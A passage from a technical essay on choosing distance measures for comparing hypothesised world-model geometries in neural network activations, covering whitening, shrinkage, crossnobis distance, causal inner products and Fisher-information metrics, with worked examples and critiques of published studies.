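4. *UU*ᵀ projects onto the space that the columns of *X* span. Each column adds up to zero because of the centring, and the columns span *n* − 1 dimensions. The lists of *n* numbers that add up to zero also form a space of *n* − 1 dimensions, so the two spaces are the same. Projecting onto this space means subtracting the average, which gives *UU*ᵀ = *I* − *J*/*n*, where every entry of *J* is 1.
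5. The table of inner products is therefore *nI* − *J*. Each state has an inner product of *n* − 1 with itself and −1 with every other state, so each squared distance is (*n* − 1) + (*n* − 1) + 2 = 2*n*.

If the covariance is calculated from the mean activations for the twelve months, the Mahalanobis distances between those means depend little on the original activations. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, the means are almost certain to be affinely independent, so all 66 distances equal √24, or about 4.90. (Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when calculating the covariance gives √22, or about 4.69.) If the months lay exactly on a circle in a plane, whitening would preserve the circle. But if the means deviate from the circle by a millionth of its radius, in enough different directions to become affinely independent, whitening enlarges the deviations until all the distances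 are equal.

The distances then give no evidence for one hypothesis over another. The Pearson and Spearman scores are undefined because the distances don't vary, although a program may print a number produced by rounding errors. The cosine score is still defined, but it depends only on the hypothesis. If the four rooms had affinely independent activations, it would be 0.91 for the corridor and 0.94 for the ring, whatever the network had learned. The actual room vectors avoid this because all four lie in one plane, as do the four states of the lamp.

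### Shrinkage moves between equal distances and Euclidean ones

Analysts rarely invert an estimated covariance matrix directly. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, the estimate has no inverse. The usual solution is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λτ*I*

Here τ is the average variance per unit and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, whitening only rescales all activations by the same factor, so the resulting distance is proportional to Euclidean distance. If the covariance is the total covariance of affinely independent states, all distances between those states become equal as λ approaches 0.

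Intermediate values can be misleading. Suppose the twelve months lie evenly around a circle in a layer of 4,096 units, with a variance of 1 along each of the circle's two directions. Irregularities add a variance of 0.01 along each of nine other directions. One can then compare the distance between opposite months, such as January and July, with the distance between neighbouring months.

| Shrinkage λ | Distance between opposite months divided by distance between neighbours |
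|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 3.25 |

A shrinkage of 0.5 leaves opposite months only 1% farther apart than neighbouring months. This is because τ is the average variance over 4,096 directions, and the months vary in only eleven of them. τ is therefore about 0.0005, which is small even compared with the irregularities.

In this example, the months keep the right order at any λ above 0 because the irregularities are equally large in all nine directions. Real irregularities vary in size from one direction to another. Shrinkage multiplies squared differences along a direction with variance *v* by *v*/((1 − λ)*v* + λτ), and at small λ the directions with the smallest *v* have the weights that differ most from the rest. The order of the pairs can then depend mainly on the directions in which the states differ least.

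The distance also depends on which matrix the analyst mixes into the noise covariance. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte shrink the covariance towards a diagonal matrix. If that matrix keeps each unit's own variance, full shrinkage gives the Euclidean distance between activations divided by each unit's noise standard deviation, not plain Euclidean distance. Standard formulas for the shrinkage weight λ are designed to make the covariance estimate accurate. They may not keep the hypotheses distinguishable, so it is worth reporting the scores for several values of λ.

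### Crossnobis distance

Even with the right covariance, noise makes ordinary distances too large. Suppose a researcher averages activations over *m* independent inputs for each state and whitens by the noise covariance. Each average then has an error variance of 1/*m* per unit, so the difference between two averages has an error variance of 2/*m* per unit. Over *p* units, this adds 2*p*/*m* to the squared distance on average. With 4,096 units and 100 inputs per state, it adds about 82. Two states with identical true means would therefore appear to be separated by a distance of about 9, more than twice the distance at which a readout reaches 97.7% accuracy.

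If this bias were the same for all pairs, it would have little effect on a Pearson score. However, Schütt and colleagues point out that it differs between pairs when some states have noisier measurements than others, or when the errors of some states are correlated. For example, two rare states with 25 inputs each would have a bias of 328 instead of 82. A hypothesis that placed rare states far apart would then fit better only because of the bias.

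Cross-validation removes the bias. Applied to Mahalanobis distance, it gives the *crossnobis* distance, which the researcher calculates as follows:

1. Divide the inputs for every state into two or more independent sets.
2. Estimate the noise covariance from the activations' deviations from the mean of their own state, shrink it if necessary, and whiten all the activations.
3. For each pair of states, calculate the difference between their averages separately in each set.
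4. Take the inner product of the difference from one set with the difference from another.
5. Average these products over all pairs of sets.

The fourth step is the important one. Let δ be the true difference, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors in the two sets. An ordinary squared distance multiplies δ + *e*₁ by itself, and the product contains *e*₁·*e*₁, which is never negative. The cross-validated version gives

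(δ + *e*₁)·(δ + *e*₂) = δ·δ + δ·*e*₂ + *e*₁·δ + *e*₁·*e*₂

If the errors are independent and average zero, so do the last three terms, which leaves the true squared distance.

*Estimating representational dissimilarity measures* (Walther, 2014) illustrates the calculation with two measurement channels. In the first run, condition A gives (0.8, 0.5) and condition B gives (0.3, 0.6), a difference of (0.5, −0.1). In the second run, the difference is (0.2, 0.2). The inner product of the two differences, 0.08, is the cross-validated estimate of the squared distance. The ordinary squared distance, calculated after averaging the two runs, is 0.125. A single pair of runs doesn't show which estimate is closer to the true value, because cross-validation removes the bias but not the random error.

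With four runs, one can multiply each run's difference by the average of the other three, split the runs into halves in all three possible ways, or multiply the two differences in each of the six pairs of runs. Walther shows that these schemes give identical results if the whitening is the same throughout.

When two states have the same true mean, crossnobis estimates are negative about as often as positive. Setting the negative ones to zero, or taking square roots, would bring back the bias. Crossnobis distance also has a meaningful zero and preserves the ratios between squared distances, so the cosine score can be used.

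### How reliable the distances are in brain data

Walther and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, compared classification accuracy, Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and correlation distance in simulations and four fMRI datasets. To measure reliability, they split the data in half, calculated a dissimilarity matrix from each half and correlated the two matrices.

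The continuous distances were substantially more reliable than classification accuracy. One reason is that accuracy is discrete, so with ten test trials it can take only eleven values. Another is that a classifier keeps the boundary it learned from some runs, so it makes errors if all the patterns shift in the next run. Whitening by the noise covariance improved the reliability of every measure, and Walther and colleagues recommend crossnobis distance over both classification accuracy and correlation distance.

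Later studies only partly support this recommendation. Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, tested noise whitening on three other fMRI datasets, with 10, 14 and 21 participants and 16, 54 and 75 conditions. Its effect on reliability varied greatly. They also cite a 2018 study by Charest, Kriegeskorte and Kay in which whitening reduced reliability unless it was combined with noise estimates from another method.

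Guggenmos et al. (2018) studied magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields from the brain, using participants with two separate recording sessions. Ritchie and colleagues report that whitening markedly improved reliability in that study. Guggenmos et al. recommend cross-validated Euclidean distance as the default. If the analyst has already whitened the data by the noise covariance, this is the same as crossnobis distance.

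High reliability doesn't show that a distance is correct. If rare states have a larger bias, that bias appears in both halves of the data and makes the two matrices more alike. The results are also hard to apply to artificial networks, because a researcher can record every unit without measurement error and easily add more inputs.

### What counts as noise in a deterministic network

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte define noise as measurement error plus the variation in a brain's response from one trial to the next. A trained network with fixed weights normally has neither, since the same input gives the same activations every time. The researcher therefore has to decide which inputs count as repetitions of one state before computing a noise covariance.

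She could vary the context, for example by letting the agent reach room A by different routes, or she could keep the route and paraphrase its description. Paraphrases would probably cause less variation, and in different directions. In the lamp example, readings against different backgrounds might vary mostly in the first unit, and readings from different sensors mostly in the second. Using the backgrounds would then favour hypothesis D, and using the sensors would favour hypothesis N, in the same network.

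The hypothesis can guide this choice. If it claims that the network tracks which room the agent is in, the repetitions should vary everything that can change while the agent stays in that room. Distances then measure how well a fixed linear readout could identify the room despite these changes.

One objection to treating variation across contexts as noise is that it isn't random. The route to room A may shift the activation a long way, but later layers also receive information about the route and could correct for the shift. Treating it as noise would then understate how well the network can tell the rooms apart. In a brain, part of the trial-to-trial variation may be impossible to predict, so later areas couldn't correct for it.

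Unbalanced inputs cause a different problem. The lamp network's day–night unit has an activation of 10 by day and −10 by night. If three quarters of the readings for one state come from daytime and three quarters for another come from night, the unit's averages are 5 and −5, and its standard deviation within each state is 8.66. After noise whitening, the gap of 10 counts as only 1.15. But if each state's readings all come from one time of day, the unit doesn't vary within states. A pseudo-inverse then ignores the unit, while light shrinkage gives it an enormous weight. The choice between pseudo-inverse and shrinkage would decide whether grouping by time of day fits best, so noise whitening can't replace balanced inputs.

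Retraining the network from a different random start is another kind of repetition, but a covariance across networks is meaningless unless the researcher first matches their units. Comparing the networks' dissimilarity matrices avoids this step. Differences between the matrices measure how far a finding generalises to other training runs, not how well a readout could tell the states apart in any one network.

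### The inverse second moment as an inner product

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a covariance-like matrix as the correct basis for measuring angles in language models. The argument starts from the last step of the network, which multiplies the final activation *h* by an output matrix to score the possible next tokens. Multiplying *h* by an invertible matrix *A* and adjusting the output matrix to compensate changes the Euclidean angles between activations but not the predictions. The paper concludes that Euclidean angles have no special status.

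Hu and colleagues' alternative assumes that activations are sums of a few basic directions, which they call atoms. They choose an inner product under which the atoms are perpendicular and equally long. If the columns of *D* are the atoms and there are as many atoms as dimensions, this inner product is *x*ᵀ(*DD*ᵀ)⁻¹*y*, up to a constant factor. In practice, they replace *DD*ᵀ with the *second moment* of the activations, the average of *kk*ᵀ over many activations *k*. The second moment is the total covariance plus *mm*ᵀ, where *m* is the average activation, so this *atomic inner product* is closely related to whitening by total covariance.

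They estimated the second moment from 100,000 activations per layer on Wikipedia text. They then measured the angles between activations for 128 people, places and other entities in models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. The angles were centred well away from 90 degrees with the Euclidean inner product, but at 90 degrees with the atomic inner product. They take this as evidence that the atomic inner product captures the underlying geometry.

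That result would appear with almost any data. After whitening by the second moment *M*, activations with *H* coordinates have an average squared length of *H*. The average inner product between two independent activations is *m*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*m*, where *m* is the average activation, and this is always below 1. With 4,096 coordinates, the ratio of the second average to the first is less than 0.00025, so the typical cosine is close to zero. A cosine equal to that ratio corresponds to an angle within about 0.01 degrees of 90. The published result is therefore unsurprising, though the algebra doesn't strictly guarantee it because the entities came from different text. Subtracting the average activation would usually centre the angles near 90 degrees too, without rescaling any direction.

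The argument from equivalent networks works after the final normalisation step. Applying an arbitrary matrix *A* throughout the residual stream, however, would change the lengths by which RMSNorm divides before each block, so the network would compute something different unless the normalisation also changed. Where the argument holds, it supports any distance that *A* doesn't affect, including Mahalanobis distance with a re-estimated noise covariance.

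Replacing *DD*ᵀ with the second moment also assumes that all atoms occur equally often and equally strongly, and are uncorrelated. If one atom is much more common than the others in Wikipedia text, whitening shrinks it more.

Some evidence suggests that the atomic inner product doesn't make everything look well separated. Hu and colleagues used it to score how distinguishable a set of directions is. Single neurons scored 0.5%, the features of existing sparse autoencoders (networks that decompose activations into many rarely active parts) scored 68.2%, and their own autoencoders scored 99.8%. The neurons' score is probably low partly because the criterion is stricter when many directions are active at once. A follow-up by the same group, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to image generators. These results concern how to decompose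 activations, and don't test whether the atomic inner product recovers a known geometry.

### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular too

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2024 and later at the ICLR conference) raises a more general objection to geometric findings after whitening. It criticises work by Park and colleagues, who whitened the output vectors of the model Gemma-2B by the covariance of those vectors. In the whitened space, the vector for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and the categories of animal formed the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

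Golechha and colleagues repeated the analysis with five nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same perpendicular directions and simplices. They also found them for animal categories after replacing the trained output vectors with random ones.

Two facts about high-dimensional spaces explain this. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle about 1.3 degrees from perpendicular. A small set of points in that many dimensions also almost always forms a simplex, because the points, like those for the twelve months, are almost always affinely independent.

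The equal-distance proof makes the objection exact. An invented category could contain January, June and October. After the twelve months are whitened by their total covariance, the average of these three has an inner product of 3 with both June and itself, so it is perpendicular to the difference between June and the average. The same is true of any other group of months, so this kind of perpendicularity can't show that the network uses a category.

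One of the researchers behind the original analysis replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, acknowledging that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines and describing new ones. Randomly shuffled output vectors still gave perpendicular directions as long as every word in the smaller category also belonged to the larger one. When the researchers estimated the two categories' vectors from separate sets of words, only the original output vectors still gave perpendicular directions.

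The separate-words test is the strongest evidence in this exchange that some of the structure comes from training, because it removes the overlap that makes invented categories look hierarchical. Researchers who compare hypothesised geometries can use the same safeguards by repeating the analysis on an untrained network with the covariance re-estimated, and by estimating the covariance from different inputs than the ones they compare. For the months, estimating the covariance from text that doesn't mention dates would avoid the equal-distance result, but whitening would still shrink any direction the months share with other common content.

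## Distances defined by what the network outputs

Mahalanobis distance scales differences between activations by how much activations vary. Other distances scale them by their effect on the network's output, so two activations are far apart if moving from one to the other changes the network's predictions a lot, even when the Euclidean distance between them is small. The case for such distances starts from the argument that Hu and colleagues made against Euclidean angles, which applies to both Euclidean and cosine distance.

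### Why predictions alone can't determine a distance

Let λ be the final activation of a language model, the vector that it multiplies by the output matrix. The output matrix has one row for each token *y*, the token's *unembedding vector* γ_y. The product λᵀγ_y is the token's score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(*y* | λ) = exp(λᵀγ_y) / Σ exp(λᵀγ_z), where the sum runs over all tokens *z*

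The argument appears in Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*:

1. The predictions depend on λ and the unembedding vectors only through the products λᵀγ_y.
2. Take any invertible matrix *A*. Replace every γ_y by *A*γ_y and every λ by *A*⁻ᵀλ, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of *A*'s transpose. The products become λᵀ*A*⁻¹*A*γ_y = λᵀγ_y, so every prediction stays the same.
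3. The loss that training minimises depends on λ and the unembedding vectors only through the predictions, so it stays the same too.
4. Unless *A* is a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale, it changes the relative lengths of the activations and the angles between them.
5. Neither the predictions nor the loss can therefore tell us which Euclidean or cosine distances are the right ones.

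If two networks make identical predictions, each network's final activations are a linear function of the other's, provided that the differences between unembedding vectors span the whole space in each network. Subtracting one token's logit from all the others removes any constant that softmax ignores, so identical predictions give identical logit differences. These differences are linear in the final activations, and the spanning condition makes it possible to solve for the activations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also requires the activations to span the space and calls the combined requirement the diversity condition. The result holds only when the predictions are exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose predictions are very close but whose activations are arranged quite differently.

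A standard transformer can realise this change without a spare matrix *A* to adjust, provided that it has separate input and output embeddings. Every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate stretch of each coordinate, followed by another rotation. In a network with RMSNorm, one can rotate the whole residual stream and then use the gains of the final normalisation step for the stretch. The last rotation can be omitted because it doesn't affect Euclidean or cosine distance. If the embeddings share one matrix, as in the Gemma models, changing the unembedding vectors also changes the input, and this construction fails.

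### One lamp network in two sets of coordinates

In this example, the two-unit lamp network has no final normalisation step, so its four state vectors can serve as final activations. Its vocabulary has four tokens, with unembedding vectors (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Multiplying the second coordinate of every activation by 4 and dividing the second coordinate of every unembedding vector by 4 gives a rewritten network that makes the same predictions. As before, hypothesis D groups the states by colour and N by brightness, and the scores are Pearson correlations.

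| Activation distance | Original, D | Original, N | Rewritten, D | Rewritten, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −0.31 | 0.85 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Logit spread | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.57 | −0.19 | 0.57 | −0.19 |

Under Euclidean distance, the best-fitting hypothesis depends on which version of the network the researcher uses. The distances in the last two rows are defined by the outputs, so they can't differ between versions.

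Cosine distance gives the same scores for both versions only because states of the same colour have proportional vectors, and a linear map keeps them proportional. In the four-room example, the vectors for A and B are perpendicular. A linear map that reduces the angle between them to 30 degrees lowers the ring's Pearson score under cosine distance from 1.00 to 0.55 and raises the corridor's from 0.32 to 0.63, so the corridor fits better than the ring.

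### The causal inner product

Since the predictions don't determine an inner product, Park and colleagues add a principle that narrows the choice. They consider binary concepts, such as male or female and English or French. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable in this sense, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed in both ways at once. A *causal inner product* makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

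To find such an inner product without listing thousands of concepts, they make three assumptions:

- Each concept has a direction. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") is parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man"), for example.
- There are enough mutually separable concepts for their directions to form a basis of the space.
- For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that the word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

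The third assumption is about the list of words and not about running text, where French passages might mention men more often. From these assumptions they derive a family of inner products and choose the simplest member:

⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′

Here γ̄ and γ̄′ are concept directions and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted once. This inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking the ordinary inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to languages in this way.

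The assumptions leave one free positive number for each concept, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. If the lamp's two coordinates correspond to two separable concepts, the free numbers allow any relative stretch of the coordinates, so either D or N can fit best even though the concepts are perpendicular and every assumption holds.

The evidence for the chosen version comes mainly from LLaMA-2-7B, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Across 27 concepts, most separable pairs were nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence because whitened random vectors easily become perpendicular too. The pairs that should not be perpendicular are more informative. The English-to-French direction had a high inner product with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, which share French, and an inner product near zero with German-to-Spanish.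 Under the Euclidean inner product, all three values were low.

Adding the activation direction for male-to-female to the final activation of prompts such as "Long live the" raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but left "King" relative to "king" unchanged. But at the last layer, the change in a logit difference is the inner product of the added vector and a difference between unembedding vectors, so the intervention mostly retests the same inner products.

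### The matching distance between activations uses the covariance itself

Comparing states requires distances between activations. Cov(γ)⁻¹ is the wrong matrix for these distances because it is meant for unembedding vectors, which change in the opposite way to activations under *A*.

Write *M* for Cov(γ)⁻¹. Each concept *W* has a direction γ̄_W among the unembedding vectors and a direction λ̄_W among the activations. Adding λ̄_W to an activation changes the odds of *W* but not those of concepts separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that λ̄_W = *M*γ̄_W under a causal inner product. We want a matrix *N* that gives two activation directions the same inner product as their unembedding counterparts:

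λ̄_Wᵀ *N* λ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ *M N M* γ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ *M* γ̄_Z

This requires *MNM* = *M*, so *N* = *M*⁻¹ = Cov(γ). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same pairing, mapping the unembedding vectors with *A* and the activations with *A*⁻ᵀ into a shared space.

There is a more direct route to the same distance, which needs no concepts at all. If two final activations differ by δ, the logit of token *y* differs by δᵀγ_y. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, so what matters is how much this difference varies across tokens. Its variance over the vocabulary is

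Var(δᵀγ) = δᵀ Cov(γ) δ

The distance is therefore the standard deviation, over the vocabulary, of the difference in logits, listed in the table above as the *logit spread*. The derivation also gives a reason for choosing these values of the free numbers, which the concepts did not determine, since other values would not give this standard deviation.

In the original lamp network, dim red and bright red are 2.00 apart in Euclidean distance, while dim red and dim green are 0.52 apart. The logit spread is 0.71 for both pairs, because the second coordinate's unembedding vectors are four times as long, which makes up for the smaller gap. In the rewritten network, Cov(γ) is a multiple of the identity matrix, so Euclidean distance is proportional to the logit spread. Using the inverse of Cov(γ) in the original network would have given the most weight to the coordinate that affects the logits least.

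### Weighting tokens by their probability

The logit spread counts every token equally, including the thousands that have almost no chance of coming next. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that logits are also not probabilities. The same change in logits can greatly alter one prediction and barely affect another.

A standard measure of the difference between two predictions *p* and *q* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*_y log(*p*_y/*q*_y). Let *A*(λ) now denote the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, so that log P(*y* | λ) = λᵀγ_y − *A*(λ). Substituting this into the definition gives the divergence between the predictions at λ and λ + δ:

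KL = *A*(λ + δ) − *A*(λ) − δᵀE[γ | λ]

Here E[γ | λ] is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It is also the gradient of *A* at λ, so the last two terms remove the constant and linear parts of *A*'s expansion around λ. The first part that remains is quadratic. The second derivative of *A* is Cov[γ | λ], the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the same probabilities, and so

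KL ≈ ½ δᵀ Cov[γ | λ] δ for small δ

The matrix Cov[γ | λ] is the *Fisher information metric* for λ. It has the same form as the logit spread, but weights each token by its probability. When λ is zero, all tokens are equally likely, so the logit spread of a difference equals its Fisher length at that point.

Elsewhere the metric changes with the state. In the original lamp network, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.0094 for a step of 0.1 along the second coordinate from dim red, which matches the exact value to four decimal places. The same step from bright green, where the network already gives one token a probability of 83%, gives only 0.0029.

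Fisher information measures small steps, but the states in a comparison may be far apart. KL divergence is awkward as a distance because it changes when the two distributions are swapped. The Fisher–Rao distance, 2 arccos Σ√(*p*_y*q*_y), is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and agrees with the Fisher metric for small steps. For the lamp, it fits D better than the logit spread does (0.57 against 0.30), though the same geometry fits best under both.

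### Testing the geometry at the softmax layer

Park, Nief and colleagues tested whether this geometry predicts the side effects of changing an activation. They used the final activations of the language model Gemma-3-4B and the corresponding vectors in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Researchers often make such a model express a concept by adding a concept direction β to the activation. In the alternative, called dual steering, each small step Δλ instead solves

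Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ

where ε sets the step's size. Among all activations with a given value along β, the end point of this path is the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

When Gemma was steered from plain verbs to third-person forms on the prompt "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Simply adding β also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to". In MetaCLIP-2, steering a caption from cat to dog by simple addition made a picture of both animals the top match partway through. Dual steering did better on all three measures of side effects. One of these was a KL divergence, and the method minimises KL divergence by construction, so the smaller changes in the ranking of unrelated outputs are more independent evidence.

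Simple addition also worked well sometimes, especially when β was the difference between average activations. So Euclidean geometry was sometimes a reasonable guide, even when judged by the network's outputs.

Another of their experiments illustrates a problem with averaging activations to compute a state's vector. Halfway between two final activations, the logits are averages of the original ones, so the probabilities are proportional to √(*p*_y*q*_y). The midpoint favours outputs that are plausible in both cases. For "a black dog" and "a white dog", it gave a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either caption did. Averaging the predictions would have kept the black dog and the white dog as alternatives. A state's average activation can therefore correspond to a prediction that the network makes for none of that state's inputs. Averaging the probabilities, or the distances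 between single inputs, avoids this problem.

The method is also hard to apply when a network is confident. The network then puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, so Cov[γ | λ] is close to zero in most directions and the equation for Δλ has no usable solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance matrix. Like shrinkage, this mixes in Euclidean distance, which brings back the dependence on coordinates.

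### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

Most comparisons of hypotheses use middle layers, where no softmax acts on the activation directly. The solution is to *pull back* the metric. Let *h* be an activation in an earlier layer and *J* the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to *h*. A small change δ*h* changes the final activation by about *J*δ*h*, so

KL ≈ ½ δ*h*ᵀ *G* δ*h*, with *G* = *J*ᵀ Cov[γ | λ] *J*

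*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) checked this formula at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth of 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This result confirms that *G* can be computed accurately and that the steps were small enough, but it can't show that *G* describes a network's internal model, because the formula holds for any smooth network.

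Picozzi also compared whole geometries across ten models with up to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent networks. For each model, Picozzi computed one matrix of Fisher–Rao distances between its next-token predictions on a shared set of texts, and other matrices of distances between its activations on those texts. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for the output matrices, 0.62 for middle-layer activations and 0.61 for last-layer activations. Converting every prediction to probabilities for the next byte made models with different tokens directly comparable, and the correlation between them was 0.91.

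Picozzi trained three architectures on eight pairs of artificial languages matched in token frequencies and unpredictability. Changing the language reproduced more than 99% of the intended squared separation between the output geometries, but changing the architecture made almost no difference.

These results show that output geometry is stable across networks, but not that it better describes what is inside them. Training pushes every model towards the same predictions, so models that predict well must have similar distances between their predictions. A researcher could also compute every output matrix without recording any activations. If a hypothesised geometry fits a matrix of Fisher–Rao distances, the researcher has learned something about the network's behaviour, which might or might not depend on an internal model arranged in the same way.

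### Does training favour some coordinates?

The equivalent networks in the first argument make the same predictions, but training may be more likely to produce some than others. One reason is weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the lamp example, the squares of the unembedding vectors' entries add up to 8.5 in the original network and 1.0 in the rewritten one. A penalty on these weights favours the rewritten network, although a penalty on the earlier weights that produce its longer activations would favour the original.

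Even without weight decay, gradient descent may align a concept's activation direction with its unembedding direction. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove that it does so on part of the prediction task, from suitable starting values, in a simplified model of language where binary concepts determine the next token. If the two directions are the same for every concept, separable concepts are perpendicular in Euclidean geometry. This follows because the activation direction λ̄_W of a concept W is always perpendicular to the unembedding direction γ̄_Z of a separable concept Z, and alignment lets us replace λ̄_W by γ̄_W.

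In Jiang and colleagues' simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two directions was between 0.97 and 0.99. In LLaMA-2-7B, matching directions were also more similar than mismatched ones, but the cosines were lower. The researchers note that their conditions can fail in real language models.

The 2023 experiments by Park and colleagues gave mixed results. In LLaMA-2-7B, the Euclidean inner product already made most separable concepts roughly perpendicular. The main exception was the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product didn't reflect meaning, but the causal inner product did. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) likewise reports that features learned from unwhitened unembedding vectors had no coherent meaning, judging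 by inspection of examples. All of this evidence concerns directions. Two concepts can be perpendicular in both geometries even when one of them has ten times as much weight in one geometry as in the other, and that difference is enough to change which hypothesis fits best.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network. But if the geometry differs between networks that compute the same function, it reflects the particular weights and the training that produced them. A researcher who wants to claim more has to show that the geometry recurs across random starts and training runs. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on that researcher. If the same geometry fits best under Euclidean distance in ten retrained networks, the choice of Euclidean distance needs no justification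 from first principles, but a single network can't provide that evidence.

### The argument depends on where one records

The freedom to apply any invertible matrix exists at the final activation, but not automatically elsewhere. Picozzi applies the same argument to hidden layers by assuming that later computations undo the change. In a standard transformer, RMSNorm prevents this unless one adds new components. If only networks with the same architecture count as equivalent, the rotations available in the middle of an RMSNorm network preserve Euclidean and cosine distances, so the identifiability argument gives no reason to reject either distance there. If any network with the same input–output behaviour counts, the argument rules out both. Yao and colleagues take the same-architecture view, in which the architecture sets the minimum freedom and an analyst may choose to allow more.

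The same freedom exists inside the network, for example in attention. Each attention head computes a query *q* and a key *k* at each position, and uses only their product *q*ᵀ*k* to decide how strongly one position attends to another. As with activations and unembedding vectors, one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and undo this in the keys without changing the product. Cosine similarity between keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of matrix. Most current models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which reduces the freedom to a separate rotation and scaling of each pair of coordinates, but the scaling can still change cosines.

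Yao and colleagues derive a replacement. If E[*qq*ᵀ] is the average of *qq*ᵀ over the queries that occur, then

*d*(*k*₁, *k*₂)² = (*k*₁ − *k*₂)ᵀ E[*qq*ᵀ] (*k*₁ − *k*₂)

is the average squared change in *q*ᵀ*k* when one key replaces the other. It plays the role that the logit spread plays at the output. The average query is not subtracted here because replacing one key changes one attention score and leaves the others alone, so there is no shared constant to ignore.

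### States with the same next-token prediction

Two states of a world model can give the same next-token prediction and differ only in what they predict after that. For example, two positions in a board game may allow the same next moves but different replies. Some states in the RRXOR process, a standard test case for belief states, also differ only in this way. An output-based distance between two such states is zero if the network's next-token predictions are exactly equal, even if its activations for them are far apart.

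At the last layer, this merging is usually incomplete. When the differences between unembedding vectors span the activation space, different final activations always give different probabilities, though the probabilities may differ only slightly. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, points to methods that speed up text generation by drafting several tokens from one final activation. Their success suggests that the activation contains information about later tokens that the next prediction doesn't need. The Fisher metric can give that information almost no weight, whereas Euclidean distance might show it clearly.

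In earlier layers, the pulled-back distance can merge different activations completely. A token's activation also affects predictions at later positions through attention. If a change in the activation affects only those later predictions, *J* maps it to zero, so the pulled-back distance is zero even though the network's output changes.

The choice of prompt can reduce the problem. Picozzi compared the geometry shared by the ten models with distances from a separate model of sentence meaning. The correlation was highest, at 0.44, when the next token answered a factual question, and fell to 0.23 after controlling for surface features of the text. A researcher studying the four rooms could likewise end each input with a question about the agent's location, though this would measure what the network can output in response to a question rather than what it represents during the walk.

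A more general remedy is to compare predictions for whole continuations. The KL divergence between two distributions over the next *m* tokens is the divergence for the first token plus the expected divergences for the later ones, each given the tokens before it. Its quadratic approximation sums the corresponding Fisher matrices in the same way. Researchers can estimate the sum by sampling continuations from the network instead of listing them all. The distance is zero only if the network predicts the same distribution over the next *m* tokens from both states. However, the researcher has to choose *m*, and the distance ignores differences that affect only predictions beyond token *m*.

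## What a formal world model says about distance

The activation distances so far depend on the network's units, noise or outputs. A researcher can also use the hypothesis to choose between them, because how much it implies determines which distances can test it. For example, the corridor hypothesis for the four rooms is a list of three doors. We made a table of distances from it by counting doors, but someone can accept the list without believing that rooms more doors apart have activations farther apart.

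### Six predictions of different strength

| Prediction | Example | Transformations that leave it intact | Activation distances that can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
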